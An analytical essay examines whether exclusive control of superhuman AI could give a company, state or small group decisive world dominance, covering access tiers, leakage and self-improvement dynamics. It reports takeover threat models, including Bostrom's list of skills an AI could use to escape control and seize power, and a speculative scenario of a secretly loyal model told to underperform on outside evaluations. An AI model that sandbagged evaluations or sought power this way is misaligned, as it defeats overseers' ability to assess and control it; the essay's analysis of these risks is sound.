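# Exclusive access to superhuman AI strategy and research as a route to decisive advantage

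## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much writing on AI policy now takes the idea for granted. The claim is roughly that if one company or government controlled AI systems that outperform people at research, planning, persuasion and hacking, and nobody else had anything comparable, those systems could produce better AI, weapons and plans faster than rivals could respond. A head start of some months might then turn into economic, military and political control that nobody can undo.

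The ideas behind decisive strategic advantage are older than the term. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces them to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing the next machine. The idea reached policy debate in 2024, which Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, credits mostly to two essays from that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

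Mateusz also separates two claims that this literature tends to merge. The first is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that a particular country can build it soon enough, in the world as it is, to justify the effort. The first does not imply the second, and most of the worthwhile disagreement is about the second.

### Obedient to whom?

The argument assumes that the AI tries to do what its controllers want. Researchers call such a system intent-aligned. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018): an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns only motive. In Christiano's example, an assistant who believes the operator likes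 apples and goes out to buy some is still aligned, even though the operator really prefers oranges.

The definition doesn't require H to be decent, to speak for many people, or to have a right to what H wants. Christiano leaves these requirements out on purpose, because he wants a word for the narrower problem of getting an AI to try to do what H wants. A complete solution to that problem would remove the danger of an AI working against its operators, but it would not determine who the operators are. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, points out that people who can align AI to a chosen goal could align it to one person, or a few, instead of to the good of society.

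Forethought expects developers to face pressure to build AI systems that put the law and ethical norms ahead of a boss's instructions, so it does not treat blind obedience as the default. It worries that the people with the most to gain from obedient systems, chief executives and heads of state, also have authority over how their organisations build and deploy them.

Assuming that the AI is obedient rules out AI takeover and leaves the question of whether people could use it to gain power. The assumption also favors the claim, because an aligned AI can still be mistaken, and a would-be ruler with a loyal but mistaken adviser may pursue a bad plan very efficiently.

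### Six skills and a very high bar

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". He also listed the skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control. The researcher Katja Grace summarised the list in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), written for a reading group on his book.

| Skill | What it is for |
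|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification (self-improvement) | Raising the AI's own capability |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and steering what others do |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

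Bostrom had in mind an AI acting on its own behalf, so some of the original uses, such as escaping human control, don't apply when a person gives the orders, but the rest still do. Self-improvement is especially important because an AI that is good at AI research might develop the other skills itself.

Bostrom counts one of these skills as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any living hacker falls well short, because it would have to outdo all the world's other hackers and defenders together, along with whatever AI they use.

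In a review that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that power grows in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their mastery over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asked whether a supercomputer might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse. A member of the reading group replied that Stone Age humans spread across the planet and chimpanzees did not, so the last increase did bring power. Both are right about the history, but it does not settle how much power the next increase would bring. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by measuring skills by their results, but someone then has to show, in each field, that superhuman AI would achieve those results.

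### Ahead, able to dominate, dominant for good

These are three different conditions, and people often offer evidence for one as if it proved another.

Being far ahead is the weakest form of advantage. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the much stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted. He adds North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. The island is poor evidence because industrial countries have little to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but his test is whether a state can impose its will without doing morally unacceptable harm, and a ruler with fewer scruples could pass that test more easily.

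Some historical cases suggest otherwise. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other participants objected that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels contributed much to these conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power would also find allies, perhaps by giving strategic advice to one side in a human war. This answers the point about rebels but not the one about disease.

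The closest modern parallel is the American atomic monopoly after 1945. Fox thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another participant doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing a huge territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Pimpale notes that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower was appalled by the expected death toll. The United States was certainly ahead and arguably able to dominate, but it did not try, and Soviet scientists, helped by spies, ended the monopoly within a few years.

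That episode shows why willingness matters. Bostrom keeps it separate from ability, while Pimpale builds it into the definition. On Pimpale's definition, an advantage is decisive only if the actor has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity might therefore give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but could not give a democracy one. This definition is more useful when people hold the advantage, since people do hold back. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain people from exploiting such an advantage, such as wariness of staking everything on a coin toss, would not restrain an artificial system. That caution still applies where people give the orders, but it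 would weaken if a superhuman strategist could make success nearly certain.

Permanent domination is harder still. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, notes that the advantage depends on its setting, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating may be much harder than threatening destruction, because it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Any advantage therefore fades unless its owner can stop others from learning. Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Forethought thinks AI could make such rule unusually durable, since the rulers could deploy systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

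### Months are not multiples

A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's present capability. A capability gap is how much more the front-runner's systems can do than the rival's at the same moment. The lead can shrink while the capability gap grows, or the reverse.

A toy calculation shows how the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose capability fits on a single scale and doubles every *d* months, and the rival follows the same curve *L* months later. The front-runner is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lead of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the factor is about 1.4, which is enough for a good product but hardly for decisive advantage. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a factor of 64, and a three-month lead still gives a factor of 8. Real capability does not fit on one scale, and being 64 times as capable need not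 mean being 64 times as powerful, but each month of lead still matters more when the whole field moves faster.

The claim therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. When Bostrom wrote, many people imagined an AI that could go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, so the first project to get there would have had no competition. Pimpale argues that today's language models point to a rise over months or years. Several projects might then be advancing at once, which he thinks would make a decisive advantage less likely. Christiano made a similar argument in Grace's 2014 discussion. He wrote that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

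The discussion concerned a team with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano pointed out that if its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. A project that began with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the increase to reach the same size. Christiano also allowed for a route that needs no such growth in output. A company might go from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent if AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of what the world values to nearly all of it. He thought this unlikely, and less likely still if people saw it coming.

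### Billions of workers, on one condition

Forethought gives the most concrete picture of the scale that proponents imagine. It suggests that by 2030 a single AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent AI. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American works, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. For comparison, Forethought cites an estimate by Ayan, Haak and Ginther of about 20 million full-time researchers and developers worldwide.

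The figure assumes that AI gets as much useful work out of each unit of computation as the human brain does. Nobody has measured this, because the system does not yet exist, so the figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. The amount of computation the brain performs is also unknown. Forethought uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and elsewhere in the report its estimates of the AI workforce run from 5 million to 50 billion. The headline figure of billions comes from the favourable end of the range. The middle, 10¹⁵ operations per second, implies about 100 million copies, or 500 million workers.

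Even 500 million is 25 times the world's research workforce, so the argument would still hold if the estimate were reduced considerably. It is more vulnerable to the objection that the calculation counts only labour. Pimpale lists among the standard criticisms that a new weapon may also require large amounts of power, physical experiments and other slow and costly inputs. Adding researchers does not shorten a test that takes a year. With a fixed amount of computation, a project can also make copies think faster only by running fewer of them, so the calculation cannot assume both the full number of copies and the higher speed.

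### Five links

Laid out in order, the route to dominance has five links.

1. One actor, the holder, has exclusive access: it can use a level of AI capability that nobody else can use.
2. The holder's capability gap over its rivals grows, most plausibly because its AI speeds up its own AI research.
3. The gap yields large gains in at least one arena that matters, such as the economy, cyber operations, political strategy or weapons.
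4. Those gains defeat the holder's rivals or make them submit, including rivals with nuclear weapons who could strike back.
5. The result lasts.

The claim is true only if all five links hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three; at 50 per cent each, about one time in thirty. These numbers are made up, and they can mislead because a single fact could settle several links together. A large enough gap, for example, would make the third, fourth and fifth all much easier to satisfy. Success in one arena might be enough for the third link. The fourth is stricter, because a single undefeated rival with the means to retaliate may be enough to stop the holder.

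The holder may be a company, a state, or a few people inside either. Forethought is most concerned about the last kind, specifically the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who might demand the best systems for themselves on grounds of security or productivity. What the links require depends on the kind of holder. A state can reveal a new weapon and gain from the threat of using it, whereas in Pimpale's example, a laboratory's secret drone swarm is valuable only while the state does not know about it. Nor do the people who make a country dominant automatically control that dominance. Grace argued that the United States might plausibly have used its atomic monopoly to dominate the world, but that it would have been hard for any small group involved to do so.

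## How access becomes exclusive and how it leaks away

Forethought describes two ways access to superhuman AI could become exclusive. The number of projects at the frontier of AI could shrink, perhaps to one, and so could the number of people within each project who can use its best systems.

### Fewer projects, and fewer people inside them

Cost is the simplest reason the field might narrow. Forethought cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs little, so the industry has some features of a natural monopoly. Faster research could also reduce the number of competitors, because the first project to automate AI research might gain a large lead before any other project automates it. Governments might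 merge projects to pool computing power or to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states, and a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought thinks such a merger could create a lead of many years. A front-runner could also prolong its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for restrictions on them.

In 2026 the market for AI models was far from a monopoly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Usage of frontier models scored about 1,150, roughly the score for nine firms of equal size. But usage is a poor guide to exclusive access, because a model that its developer keeps to itself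 has no customers and so doesn't affect the index. The scores further up the supply chain are more worrying. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000, because one company makes them all. A company that controls such a bottleneck could deny rivals the hardware they need, and so gain exclusive access without a breakthrough in AI.

Inside a project, access first narrows through permissions. Forethought reported in 2025 that many employees could use the newest models with few guardrails, while the public got a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, developers will have good reasons to limit what their staff can do with them. Leaders might demand an exemption from those limits. They also influence who gets computing power, so they could run more copies for their own purposes than anyone else in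 the project.

Many researchers need access to a powerful model mainly because they use it to build the next one. If AI systems did that work, this reason would disappear, and a few executives could direct all of the research themselves. The difficulty is that restricting staff access is also a sensible response to a dangerous model. Such a restriction may keep a disgruntled engineer from using a model with superhuman hacking skills, but the people who imposed it still have access.

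### The hidden frontier

Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and in April 2025 Forethought found no rule that required them to disclose what those models could do. The best model in existence may therefore be more capable than the best public one. A developer can hide a model simply by not mentioning it. Forethought also describes a more elaborate, speculative deception, in which a small group has a model that is secretly loyal to them and tells it to do badly on outside evaluations.

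OpenAI had at least three levels of access in August 2026. The public could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused many requests related to hacking. Vetted security teams could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused fewer. Astra was a level above both, and OpenAI had not released it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports more cautiously that OpenAI could not rule out such abilities. Outsiders knew about Astra because OpenAI chose to tell them. By the end of November, OpenAI was offering customers Astra with standard safeguards, along with newer models.

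### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported the company's concern that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Google, which builds competing frontier models, could therefore use Anthropic's best system, though only for defensive security work.

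Anthropic widened access after two months. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. The total of about 200 organisations was still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic thought would need such tools.

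Anthropic kept vetting users for later versions of Mythos, apart from an interruption when the US government imposed export controls. In mid-November, under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, approved security teams and life scientists could use the newest version for $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic stored their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so by then the vetted users' main advantage was permission to do that work.

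OpenAI moved faster towards general release. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and two weeks later, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes, it began a limited preview of a more permissive cyber version. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But under Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, OpenAI does decide who gets the strongest tools. The terms that OpenAI had in place by the end of November set up two tiers:

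- Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply.
- Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cyber work, and only businesses and other approved organisations can normally get it. The most advanced of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval.

Customers may not resell or pass on access, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

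Under both schemes, the developer runs the model and sells access to it. Partners don't receive the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and the developer can end their access. Glasswing and Daybreak therefore share the benefits of a capability much more widely than control over it. They also reveal little about who inside Anthropic or OpenAI could use the same models without limits.

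Anthropic's head start over its nearest competitor was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one model family. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must have been close already. The interval is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead, because both companies had their models before they announced them. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

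### How a capability gets out

In the April episode, two developers with similar methods and plenty of computing power independently reached similar results. A rival that is further behind can still benefit from knowing that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and work to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

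Epoch points out that even a rival who instantly understood a new model would still need to train its own, which might take three months while the leader moved on. The rival would also need an initial clue to work from, and a developer that hides its model doesn't provide one.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The copy is less capable, especially if it is small. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch guesses that distillation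 makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

Distillation requires access to the better model, so a developer can stop it by withholding the model. Withholding only some of the model's abilities may also help. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of other open-weight models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is a guess about one model, but it would make sense if the models Moonshot could learn from refused to write exploits, since distillation can't copy answers that a model never gives.

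Staff carry knowledge between companies too, by changing jobs or by talking. Epoch AI notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction. The leaders pay more, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff moves therefore spread ideas around the industry without clearly helping the developers who are behind.

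A rival that stole the weights would avoid most of this work. It would have the complete model as of the day of the theft and would need only the hardware to run it. The developer could not monitor or ban users of that copy. Nobody can say how much theft erodes exclusive access, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise it.

Finally, a developer may publish a model's weights on purpose. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't take it back. Companies change their minds about whether to do this. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu abandoned closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

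CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published that month, therefore goes too far in arguing that open models had come close enough to the frontier to make withholding Mythos pointless. But an open model can help the victims of whoever holds a stronger one, even if it doesn't match the frontier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it.

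### How far behind are open models?

The most systematic evidence on leakage compares open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on average, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and calculated how long ago the best closed model had been no better. To allow for statistical uncertainty, it used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled scores. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the gap would have been six months.

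AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from February, which put it four months behind. On the network attacks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI's measurements for most of 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

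Later figures don't continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber skills, was six to seven months behind.

| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
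| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Open models stayed within about seven months of released closed models throughout 2026 in every area these studies measured. The tests differ too much to show that the gap has widened again.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. Epoch and AISI measured the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. The holder's lead is the forward-looking gap, the time the laggard still needs to catch up, which nobody can observe until it has done so. The two gaps are equal if the laggard keeps following the same path at the same speed, but they differ when the frontier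 jumps. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, since GLM-5.2 had only matched earlier models.

The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a closed developer uses a model privately for five months before release and an open-weight developer does so for one, a measured gap of four months is really a gap of eight. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low for this reason and because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where developers can't tune their models to the questions. AISI notes a smaller error in the other direction, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

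Rival developers, though, are a nearer threat to exclusive access than open models are. The open-weight gap indicates how long it takes for everyone to get a capability, but exclusive access ends as soon as a second developer has it. In the same Epoch AI data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the index. The closest models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157, with overlapping margins of error, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Among the released models of spring 2026, no company had anything close to exclusive access, so any large lead would have to come from models that were still internal.

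### Would automation stop the leaks?

Several of these leaks depend on people. If AI systems do all the research, hardly anyone knows the important secrets, so rivals have almost no one to hire or bribe and no human research team in which to place a spy. A developer can probably keep its AI systems from revealing secrets more easily than it could thousands of employees, and better AI may help it keep hackers out. The first project to automate its research might therefore become both much faster and much more secretive.

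This is convincing about staff, but staff moves may not have been the main leak. People move in both directions, and Epoch AI considers distillation a better explanation of how developers with less computing power keep up. Distillation and imitation depend on what the holder sells or demonstrates. By releasing a reasoning model, OpenAI showed others that such models worked, and the release would have shown this even if no human had helped build the model. A holder can keep its model private, but it then gives up sales income that it may need to pay for the next one.

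Secrecy also doesn't stop a rival that is already close from making the same discoveries on its own. In April 2026, OpenAI released a model comparable to Anthropic's without needing Anthropic's secrets. An automated project would be safe from independent discovery only if it were far ahead when it became secret, or if its rivals lacked the chips to catch up.

Automating AI research makes stealing a model harder in some ways but much more rewarding, because the thief can use the stolen model to develop the next one instead of needing human researchers. Fewer people could hand the model over, but each of them would have access to everything, which is one reason Forethought wants security that holds even against senior executives.

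A rival that stole the model would still need computing power to run it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A rival with a tenth of the holder's hardware could run about a tenth as many copies. Those copies would be as capable as the holder's at first, but they would fall behind if the holder used its larger number of copies to improve the model faster.

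## How a research lead could grow

The most plausible way for a lead to grow is for the holder's AI to do AI research. Much of that research makes software more efficient. A better training method produces the same model with less computing power, and better code runs more copies of a model on the same chips. If AI systems do this work, each improvement helps with the next:

1. A developer trains a model that is good enough to do AI research.
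2. It runs many copies of the model as researchers on its own chips.
3. The copies find ways to make AI software more efficient.
4. The developer uses those methods to train a better model, run more copies, or both, without buying any hardware.
5. The new copies start the next round.

Software improved quickly even when people did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a language model to the level of GPT-2 took about 1/700 as much time in 2026 as it did in 2019, when GPT-2 came out. Training efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. It is an open question how that doubling time will change when AI takes over the research.

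### Is each round faster than the last?

Even if a machine can design better machines, an intelligence explosion might not follow, because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more work. I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow, but the outcome depends on the returns to research, usually written as r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the simplest cases in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles efficiency and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

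Suppose a developer's AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips do each month. The next doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the AI now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and at r = 2, about 29 per cent less. At r = 0.7, each takes about 35 per cent longer, so progress keeps slowing.

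Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite the estimates of returns in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, along with others, as evidence that past software progress would not have kept accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers. Any acceleration would have to come from the extra loop, in which better software also enlarges or improves the AI workforce.

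When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each triples every year, so r is 1. But the estimates they collect for algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times a year, for training at small scale, to 10 times a year for all methods together. If research effort still triples, r could be from about 0.4 to 2.1. More elaborate models also depend on uncertain inputs. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

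### Experiments need chips

Researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. A thousand AI systems added as researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would need some of those chips to run. If progress is limited mainly by experiments, most of these systems would be waiting for chips.

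How serious this is depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from how developers respond to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest an easy way to learn more: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

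The reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a little evidence for this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed two of the most active contributors, and that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An AI with better judgement could skip many of those. More efficient software also reduces the compute each test needs, as long as researchers don't need ever larger tests.

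That last condition may not hold. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that some improvements only help when a developer has enough computing power to use them. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, raising A above T does not increase capability.

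METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. It says the evidence for each is not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The shortage of chips seems a better argument against an endless explosion than against a short burst. A burst of four doublings would make software 16 times as efficient, which might be enough for a decisive advantage.

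### A four-month lead

A leader's advantage can grow even if the follower doesn't slow down and stays the same number of months behind. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 6 months and the follower is 4 months behind. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/6), or about 1.6. The leader then automates its research, and its doubling time falls to 1.5 months. The follower needs 4 months to reach the point where the leader automated. By then the leader has improved by a factor of 2^(4/1.5), or about 6.3, which is the new gap. If the leader's doubling time had fallen to 1 month, the gap would be a factor of 16.

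What happens next depends on how long the faster pace lasts. The table assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader, automates 4 months later, and then gets the same speed-up.

| Months after the leader automates | Both settle at a 1.5-month doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | After 4 fast months, each returns to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
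| 4 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 260 | 1.6 |

If the leader and the follower speed up equally, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. If the speed-up keeps rising, the gap grows faster and faster, and a value of r just under 1.2 would be enough to give the figures in that column. The same calculation implies that the leader becomes infinitely efficient in month 15, so something would have to interrupt the growth. If the speed-up stalls, the follower gets the same burst of progress 4 months later and the gap shrinks to its original size. The leader then has only a few months to use its advantage in a way the follower cannot undo.

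Cunningham and colleagues' estimates can be used to convert a lead in software efficiency into a lead in capability. They imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if better software helps as much as an equal increase in training compute. An efficiency gap of 1.6 times then equals about 3 points, similar to the gaps between the leading companies' best released models in May 2026. A gap of 6.3 times equals 12 points, and 16 times equals 18. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The leader in this example would have most of that advantage, which is a large lead but hardly enough to make the follower helpless.

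Progress will probably stall at some point. AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model involves two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI makes the first step free, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the second. Some parts also have a limit on how far they can improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already gets half the performance they can deliver, further work can at most double it.

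Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but can't reach the rest, so extrapolating from the first few months of automation could overstate later progress. But progress may resume when the next model arrives, just as a better robot can reach higher branches.

### Kokotajlo's case for a slow route

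*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that dominance doesn't require a sudden explosion. Kokotajlo imagined AI transforming the world as the Industrial Revolution did, with steady growth across many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 3 years at 10 times the speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times, would contain as much progress as 30 years of the Industrial Revolution. He thought 30-year leads had been enough in the past for one nation to gain a decisive advantage over others. The leading project could keep its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

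The opposing view, as Kokotajlo paraphrased it, is that trade and theft would spread the technology, so other projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and coalitions would form against it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, similarly argued that in a slow rise, commercial developers would probably license copies of their AI, and competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives. When a critic raised trade, Kokotajlo replied that the leading project could still hoard technology and lengthen its lead. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this when they sell access to a model but keep its weights.

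A more serious weakness in his argument is that leaks might speed up as well. Suppose technology advances 10 times faster and rivals still need 3 years to copy it. They are then behind by 30 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If they also learn to copy 10 times faster, their delay falls to 0.3 years and they are behind by only 3 years' worth, as they would have been without AI. Kokotajlo accepted that his argument fails in that case. He later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and published an improved version.

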